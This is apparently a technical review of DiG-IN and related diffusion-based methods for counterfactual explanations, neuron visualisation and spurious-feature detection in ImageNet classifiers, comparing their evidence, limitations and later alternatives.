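Augustin and colleagues compared UVCEs with DVCEs in a user study. They drew 30 image pairs at random from more than 3,000 counterfactuals between similar ImageNet classes, leaving out cases where either method reached a confidence below 0.8. Thirty unpaid volunteers, who had not seen the pictures before, each rated between one and 30 pairs. For each pair, they saw the original, four training photographs of the target class, and the two counterfactuals in random order without method names.

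| Judgement | DVCE | UVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Changes mainly the object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Better of the two (22.5% rated them equal) | 18.1% | 59.5% |

The preference held across most of the image pairs, with more participants choosing the UVCE on 23 of the 30, more choosing the DVCE on six, and one tie. The DVCE figures are close to those from a study in the 2022 work, in which 20 users rated 34.7% of DVCEs realistic and 62.0% meaningful, although that study used a robust classifier and worded its questions differently.

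Because of the 0.8 threshold, the study can't show how often either method fails to change the classifier's answer. It also measures only whether participants thought a picture looked like a good Redbone, and an image editor that ignored the classifier could do well on that. One could test the explanations by showing people some UVCEs and then asking them to predict the classifier's answers on new photographs.

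### The classifier's idea of a class, or the generator's

DiG-IN replaced the robust classifier with a text prompt that names the target class. As Wang and colleagues object, this lets what Stable Diffusion has learned about the class affect the picture. Swapping the class name in the prompt changes the picture before the classifier has any influence, and sometimes this accounts for most of the change. When Augustin and colleagues turned a polar bear into a brown bear, the swap alone gave a confidence of 0.76, and the optimisation raised it to 0.92. Most of the visible difference between those two bears is therefore little evidence about the classifier.

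Farid and colleagues' method, LDCE, uses the generator more cautiously. It compares the classifier's gradient with the direction the generator would move to draw the target class. Where the two differ by more than a set angle, 50° in the text-guided ImageNet experiments, LDCE sets the gradient to zero. The generator can therefore block the classifier's changes, but it doesn't add its own based on the class name. LDCE still favours features that the generator associates with the class, so it could filter out an odd feature that the classifier uses.

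To see how much the classifier matters in DiG-IN, Augustin and colleagues made UVCEs of the same five photographs with four different guiding classifiers: ViT-B, two versions of ConvNeXt, and EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. They then measured the confidence of all four classifiers on every picture. These are the results for a custard apple that was to become a jackfruit:

| Guiding classifier | Confidence of ViT-B | ConvNeXt-L | ConvNeXt-V2-H | EVA02-L |
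|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-H | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| EVA02-L | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The guiding classifier influences the picture. ViT-B gives a confidence of 0.99 to the picture it guided and 0.03 to the one EVA02 guided. If the pictures depended only on Stable Diffusion, all four would be nearly the same, and each classifier would give them similar confidences. The random crops in the search can cause some variation between runs, but probably not enough to explain this difference.

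We can't tell from the numbers what EVA02 was responding to. It may accept a wider range of fruit as jackfruit than the other classifiers do, or the search may have found a quirk of EVA02 that is closer to an adversarial example. Agreement between classifiers is also hard to interpret. Across the five photographs, the classifiers that had not guided the search gave the target class a confidence above 0.5 in 50 of 60 cases. This agreement makes adversarial patterns unlikely in those cases, but it would also occur if Stable Diffusion had drawn a convincing example of the class.

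The random-network test would be a good control here, because any features of the target class in the resulting pictures would have to come from Stable Diffusion. A precaution that takes less compute is to compare the UVCE with the picture right after the prompt swap, since only the optimisation can cause differences between them. The background penalty causes some of those differences, so the comparison is most useful on the object.

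### Explaining mistakes

A UVCE can also start from a photograph that the classifier gets wrong, with the correct class as the target. It then shows what would have to change in the photograph for the classifier to get it right. Augustin and colleagues did this for the stone viaducts that the zero-shot CLIP classifier labels "steel arch bridge". In one example, CLIP's confidence in "steel arch bridge" dropped from 0.99 to 0.01 and its confidence in "viaduct" rose from 0.00 to 0.99. In another, its confidence in "steel arch bridge" dropped from 0.82 to 0.01 and its confidence in "viaduct" rose from 0.18 to 0.99.

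The shape of the arch changed, and Augustin and colleagues conclude that CLIP seems to separate the two classes by that shape and therefore misclassifies narrow stone bridges. This hypothesis is plausible, but it is based on two pictures. Running CLIP on photographs of real stone bridges with different arches would test it.

Farid and colleagues did this kind of check by using LDCE on mistakes by ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. The counterfactuals suggested that the network failed on young bald eagles, which don't yet have white heads, mistook painted wooden spoons for maracas, and confused closed-toe sandals with running shoes. On 50 web photographs of each kind, it was wrong 88%, 74% and 48% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on half of these photographs reduced the error rates on the other half by 40%, 32% and 16%. Correctly predicting errors on new photographs and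 then reducing them is much stronger evidence for these explanations than convincing pictures alone.

Augustin and colleagues also made UVCEs for nine errors by EVA02, which agrees with 90.05% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set. They found that most of these errors came from the dataset. Either the photograph contained several objects but had only one label, or the label was wrong. EVA02's real accuracy is therefore probably higher than its score. Seeing the original and the UVCE side by side makes it easier for a person to notice a bad label, though the search can't detect one by itself.

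The objection about the prompt applies only in part to these nine cases. The caption DiG-IN uses to reproduce each photograph already contains the correct class name, so there is no name to swap and the change has to come from the classifier's gradient. In eight cases, confidence in the labelled class ended between 0.60 and 0.84. In the ninth, a photograph labelled "face powder" that EVA02 had classified as "paintbrush", it rose only from 0.02 to 0.30.

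### When the result is not a counterfactual

Some failures are easy to spot from their low confidence, such as the person that Stable Diffusion generated for "Clumber", but others have high confidence. When Augustin and colleagues changed a 2011 Audi S6 into a 1993 Volvo 240, the classifier's confidence reached 0.99, but swapping the prompt had altered the structure of the picture and the optimisation never restored it. The mask covered the original car, so the penalty had no effect on that region. Whether the optimisation will restore the structure is hard to predict. When the starting image was a polar bear, the swap disrupted the layout for both "brown bear" and "American black bear". The optimisation recovered it for the brown bear, but the black bear ended up too different from the original despite a confidence of 0.85.

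If the mask misses part of the object, the penalty limits changes that the new class needs, and if it spills into the background, that part of the scene can change without penalty. Augustin and colleagues found HQ-SAM reliable enough overall. Even with a good mask, 20 rounds can be too few to both raise the confidence and preserve the layout.

Even a good mask can hide the reason for a classifier's answer if that reason lies outside the object. If a classifier recognises crabs by the sand around them, a UVCE that preserves the background will probably change the crab and not reveal the role of the sand. DiG-IN can investigate the background by reversing the mask, as it does when studying single neurons.

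### Newer methods

Later work has mostly tried to make the changes more local and the search faster. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a jay that an earlier method turned into a bulbul, another bird. The method changed the head, feathers, branch and copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had mattered. The paper's own method, RCSB, redraws only what is inside a chosen region. An investigator can change only the head in one picture and only the body in another, then see which is enough to change the classifier's answer. A UVCE can't separate the effects of the head and body because its mask covers the whole bird.

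*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's gradient to select the region it edits. At every denoising step, it finds the 5% or 10% of pixels where the gradient is largest, widens that area slightly, and edits only there. The region can therefore include the background if the classifier responds to it. MaskDiME extends DiME, an early diffusion-based method, and runs more than 30 times faster than the baseline. Guo and colleagues tested it on faces, street scenes and pairs of similar ImageNet classes.

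*FiRe*, by Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), is faster still. It keeps the image at one noise level, uses a generator that can predict the clean picture in a single step, and stops as soon as the classifier's confidence in the target passes a threshold. It made 1,000 counterfactuals of smiling or unsmiling faces in 6.37 minutes, about 0.4 seconds each. That is about three times as fast as MaskDiME, with an eighth of the computation. These faces were only 128 by 128 pixels. The other tests used larger faces and chest X-rays, not ImageNet.

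These speeds don't show how many times slower DiG-IN is. A UVCE is certainly slow by comparison, because it takes 400 denoising steps at 512 by 512 pixels, each with a backward pass. But Zeng and colleagues exclude methods that use latent diffusion or text guidance from their comparison, arguing that they rely on information from outside the classifier, and DiG-IN uses both. Sobieski and colleagues mention DiG-IN among earlier work that uses Stable Diffusion.

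The newer methods report the flip rate, the share of pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class, and the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. The evidence for UVCEs is mainly the user study. Neither kind of evidence is enough to tell whether an explanation is faithful, since an adversarial example also counts as a flip. On ImageNet, Farid and colleagues got a flip rate of 98.4% without LDCE's gradient filter and 84.4% with the text-guided version of it, but they consider the filtered pictures better explanations.

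## Showing what a neuron responds to and testing for spurious features

DiG-IN can also check whether a classifier relies on the background, such as the sand around a crab, by examining the neurons just before the classifier's decision. The last layer multiplies each neuron's activation $\phi_j(x)$ by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the logit of class $k$, the score that the softmax turns into a confidence:

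$$f_k(x)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)+b_k$$

A neuron with a large positive weight for "fiddler crab" raises that class's score whenever it is active, whether the crab or the sand activated it. To tell which, an investigator has to find out what the neuron responds to.

### Pictures made for one neuron

The usual method is to sort the training photographs by the neuron's activation and look at the top few. These are ambiguous because each contains several things. If the top five all show a boat on a lake with hills behind it, the neuron might respond to boats, water, hills or some combination. DiG-IN generates pictures for the neuron instead:

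1. CogAgent, a vision-language model, lists the objects in the five training photographs with the highest activation.
2. Stable Diffusion draws eight pictures of each object from the prompt "a photograph of a [object]".
3. The prompt whose pictures have the highest average activation becomes the starting point.
4. The usual search then minimises $L(x)=-\phi_n(x)$, which maximises the activation of neuron $n$.

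Augustin and colleagues applied this to an SE-ResNet, a 152-layer convolutional network. For three of its neurons, they compared activations on two top training photographs, two pictures from the best prompt alone, and two pictures from the full search.

| Neuron | Best prompt word | Training photographs | Prompt alone | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 | Water | 7.95, 7.24 | 0.02, 2.12 | 17.61, 16.42 |
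| 798 | Water | 5.84, 5.31 | 0.81, 0.35 | 10.66, 12.83 |
| 90 | Hill | 7.57, 5.89 | 0.23, 2.51 | 7.90, 15.13 |

"Water" was the best word for neuron 494, but one picture of water hardly activated it. The word is too vague, because this network has at least four neurons that each respond to a different kind of water. Each had an average activation between 12.66 and 18.21 on its own pictures, while the highest average for any of them on another's pictures was 2.67. Augustin and colleagues found similar groups for reddish sand and for leaves, with separate neurons for yellow leaves on the ground, withered leaves and green bushes. Someone who saw only the top training photographs could easily label all four water neurons "water" and miss the differences.

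Augustin and colleagues also compared activation strength for 16 neurons, including neuron 90. For every neuron, the average activation over the generated pictures was higher than the maximum over the training photographs, by 3% to 109%. One likely reason is that neurons in this layer of a ResNet average their response over the whole picture, so a picture filled with the right kind of water activates a neuron more strongly than a picture of a lake with a boat on it.

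Such a picture helps isolate a feature but is less useful for predicting how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs, where its activation is much lower. The high activations could also come partly from adversarial patterns. The low activations of the other water neurons don't rule that out, since a pattern aimed at one neuron doesn't have to affect the others. A good check would be to retrieve real photographs that resemble the generated ones and measure the neuron's activation on them, much as DASH does for hallucinations.

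### Raising and lowering a neuron in a real photograph

A neuron counterfactual is a version of a real photograph that DiG-IN has changed to raise or lower one neuron's activation while keeping the main object. The search starts from the same inversion as a UVCE and uses the same settings, but the penalty now applies to the object and leaves the background free to change:

$$\max\;\phi_n(x)-w_{\text{VAE}}\big\|S_{\text{VAE}}\odot(z_0-\mathcal{E}(\hat x))\big\|_2^2-w_{\text{PX}}\big\|S_{\text{PX}}\odot(x-\hat x)\big\|_2^2$$

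To lower the activation, the search reverses the sign of $\phi_n(x)$ and keeps the penalties.

Augustin and colleagues tried this on neurons labelled in Salient ImageNet, a 2022 project by Singla and Feizi. For each class, Singla and Feizi took the five neurons that contributed most, on average, to its score. Five people then judged, mainly from heatmaps, whether each neuron responded to the object (a core feature) or to something else (a spurious feature).

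Neuron 870 is one of the spurious neurons for "fiddler crab". In one photograph, lowering its activation from 2.24 to 0.02 removed the sand and left the crab, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04. Raising the activation to 5.74 made the sand more prominent and raised the confidence to 0.99. Neuron 565 had a similar effect on "prairie chicken", with dry grass in place of sand.

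Other neurons in the paper give less clear results. Each row below covers six photographs and shows the lowest and highest confidence in the class.

| Neuron and class | Original photographs | Neuron lowered | Neuron raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870, fiddler crab | 0.86–0.99 | 0.00–0.34 | 0.95–0.99 |
| 565, prairie chicken | 0.57–0.99 | 0.00–0.64 | 0.80–0.99 |
| 1772, gondola | 0.96–0.99 | 0.48–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
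| 595, bee | 0.46–0.91 | 0.02–0.76 | 0.22–0.84 |

Lowering the gondola neuron's activation left the confidence at 0.87 or above in five of the six photographs. The classifier evidently recognises most of these gondolas without the feature, so a neuron can respond to the background without having much influence on the prediction.

The bee neuron is stranger, because in five photographs the confidence fell both when the neuron's activation was raised and when it was lowered. In the sixth, the confidence rose both times, from 0.52 to 0.78 in one edit and to 0.76 in the other. The neuron's own contribution to the "bee" score can't explain this, because it moves in opposite directions in the two edits. Changing the background also changes other neurons and the scores of other classes, and these side effects must have outweighed the neuron's contribution in one of the two edits. A neuron counterfactual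 therefore tests the effect of a whole edit, such as removing the sand, and doesn't isolate the effect of one neuron.

### The feature attack

Salient ImageNet visualised neurons with a method called the feature attack, which starts from a photograph and changes the pixels directly to maximise a neuron's activation, within a limit on the total change. The attack reaches higher activations than DiG-IN. For two fiddler crab photographs, it raised neuron 870 to 9.76 and 10.06, compared with 5.74 and 3.10 for DiG-IN.

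But the attacked pictures consist mostly of artificial patterns, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" was 0.00 for both. For DiG-IN's pictures, which visibly contained more sand, the confidence was 0.99 and 0.95. A higher activation is of little use if the picture no longer resembles any the classifier would be given in practice.

The feature attack produces recognisable patterns only because Salient ImageNet used an adversarially robust ResNet-50. DiG-IN's neuron counterfactuals use neurons from the same network, so they are an easier test than counterfactuals for an ordinary classifier. The SE-ResNet pictures are better evidence that the method works on other classifiers, though they don't start from real photographs.

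### A heatmap check on eight neurons

To measure how much a neuron responds to the background, Augustin and colleagues made counterfactuals for four neurons labelled spurious and four labelled core. They outlined the object in each picture and discarded pictures where it had disappeared or filled the frame. They then used HiResCAM to produce a heatmap of the regions that activated the neuron, and measured the share of the heatmap outside the object.

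The background share was 0.77 to 0.86 for the spurious neurons and 0.31 to 0.50 for the core ones. The two groups don't overlap, which supports the earlier human labels. However, the search can alter only the background freely, so it tends to put activating features there even when the neuron normally responds to the object. This bias, which Augustin and colleagues acknowledge, raises the share for both groups, so it doesn't readily explain the gap between them, but it makes the individual values hard to interpret. For example, half of the heatmap for a core fiddler crab neuron lay outside the crab, and the search may have caused some of that.

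The measure also doesn't correct for the size of the object. If a crab covers a fifth of the picture, an evenly spread heatmap would have a background share of 0.8, about the same as a spurious neuron's. Running the heatmaps on the original photographs and comparing each share with the background's area would separate these effects.

### When the feature alone triggers the class

Removing the sand shows that the classifier uses it to recognise a crab that is present. A spurious feature is harmful only if it makes the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. Augustin and colleagues think their neuron counterfactuals strongly suggest harmful spurious features, but the crab is still in all of those pictures, so a proper test has to start from a photograph of something else.

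For this test they used features from their group's earlier paper, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), which had searched for harmful features in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The search used class-wise neural PCA, which looks for combinations of neurons because a single neuron often serves several classes. For example, neuron 1697 of the Salient ImageNet network is spurious for both "great white shark" and "albatross".

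The technique first multiplies each activation by its weight for class $k$, which gives a list of contributions $\psi_k(x)=w_k\odot\phi(x)$. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_l$ in which these lists vary most across the training photographs of the class. If some hummingbird photographs contain a feeder and others don't, one direction may correspond to the feeder. The contribution of component $l$ to the logit is

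$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)=\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle\,\big\langle\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\,v_l\big\rangle$$

where $\bar\psi_k$ is the average list for the class. The second factor measures how far the picture lies along the direction, and the first, the sum of the entries of $v_l$, converts that distance into points of the logit. Added together, the contributions of all components equal the logit, apart from a constant.

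Neuhaus and colleagues generated a picture for each of the 128 most variable components of a class, starting from a plain grey image. They kept the ten pictures with the highest confidence in the class and had a person inspect them alongside training photographs. This took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the labels, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

DiG-IN can raise one of these components in a photograph of another class. The component for "great white shark" corresponds to water and foam. When Augustin and colleagues raised it in a photograph of a fireboat, the surface of the water changed and the classifier predicted "great white shark", although the boat was still visible and DiG-IN had not added a shark. The same happened with a photograph of an alligator. Raising the water-jet component of "fireboat" increased the classifier's confidence in that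 class from 0.00 to 0.97 for a grey whale and from 0.22 to 0.99 for a pirate ship.

The shark errors are less confident. The water alone was enough to change the predicted class to "great white shark" in these two pictures, but the confidence rose only from 0.02 to 0.29 for the fireboat and from 0.09 to 0.41 for the alligator. In the fireboat picture, the component's contribution to the logit rose by 6.23, from −2.85 to 3.38. If nothing else had changed, that would have raised the confidence to about 0.9, and the same calculation for the alligator also gives about 0.9. The edit must therefore have raised the scores of other classes or weakened other evidence for a shark.

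### Real photographs without the object

Four edited pictures can't show how common such errors are, and Neuhaus and colleagues had already collected much stronger evidence from real photographs. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, none of which contain the object that the feature is associated with. They found, for example, that classifiers label bird feeders "hummingbird" and graffiti "freight car". Classifiers can even label photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

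For each feature, they tested how well a classifier's confidence separates these photographs from real test photographs of the class. A score of 1 means every real example gets a higher confidence than every photograph with only the spurious feature, and 0.5 is chance. The averages were 0.630 for the robust ResNet-50 in which they had found the features, 0.803 for a ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 0.910 for a ConvNeXt-L first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders, are separate classes in the larger version, which probably helps the second ConvNeXt-L.

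Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers got it wrong, so these scores don't measure how often classifiers fail in general. They also ranked the candidate photographs by the robust network's components. That network's score is therefore low partly because of how the photographs were selected. The scores of classifiers not used in the selection are more informative, and they show that the features transfer to other architectures.

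Neuhaus and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors without retraining, using a method called SpuFix. Whenever a spurious component adds to the logit of its class, SpuFix subtracts that contribution. It leaves negative contributions alone because they correspond to different features. The robust ResNet-50's score rose to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. With a version of SpuFix adapted to other networks, the first ConvNeXt-L's score rose only to 0.819, and its accuracy did not change. The dependence on spurious features evidently extends beyond the components that SpuFix removes.

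### Neurons with more than one meaning

DiG-IN produces pictures of one concept per neuron, and Augustin and colleagues don't claim to find every concept. If a neuron responds to both waterfalls and zebras, the search uses whichever prompt gives the higher activation, and the investigator may never see the other concept.

How much this matters depends on how many neurons respond to a single feature. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied Rosetta neurons, which respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. In vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons. As models grow, Rosetta neurons become more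 selective for one feature, while the other neurons remain less selective and make up a growing majority.

A single picture is therefore likely to describe a shrinking share of neurons well. The comparison with DiG-IN is loose, because Dravid and colleagues studied neurons inside transformer blocks, whereas DiG-IN visualises neurons just before the final decision.

### Later methods

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, object to using a generative model because an investigator can't tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the generator. Their method optimises an image directly, matching the statistics of the network's internal activations to those of real image patches that strongly activate the neuron, rather than maximising the neuron's activation. This discourages the repetition that earlier direct methods often produced. The choice of patches brings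 back some of the ambiguity of the top training images, so VITAL weights each internal feature by its estimated relevance to the neuron.

The objection applies to DiG-IN to some extent, but less than to UVCEs. The searches for neurons 494 and 798 both started from the word "water" and ended with pictures that activated one neuron and not the other, so the neurons must have influenced the search. The generator may still have supplied the other content in the pictures.

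Another recent method, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), uses gradients to choose the words of a Stable Diffusion prompt so that the resulting images activate a chosen neuron or class. A vision-language model then writes a report on the classifier's apparent biases. DEXTER needs no training photographs, whereas DiG-IN uses them to find its starting prompt. An earlier method, DiffExplainer, optimises a prompt without restricting it to real words. In a study with 100 participants, DEXTER's images did better on similarity of meaning and context, while DiffExplainer's did better on shape, texture and colour. Real words are easier to read but probably make it harder to specify a particular texture.

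LINE, by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), doesn't use gradients. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them is the concept's score. The language model is then given the scores so far and proposes another concept, ten times by default. For one neuron, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". LINE also keeps a record of every concept tested, so an investigator can notice when unrelated concepts score highly. DiG-IN's single result would not show this.

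CoSy is a benchmark that tests whether a neuron responds more to generated pictures of its label than to other images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.97 out of 1, and the next best method scored 0.88. The benchmark suits LINE, which also chooses its labels by their effect on generated pictures. When Zaigrajew and colleagues instead measured how closely a neuron's activations followed how well images matched its label, Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE on both networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes.
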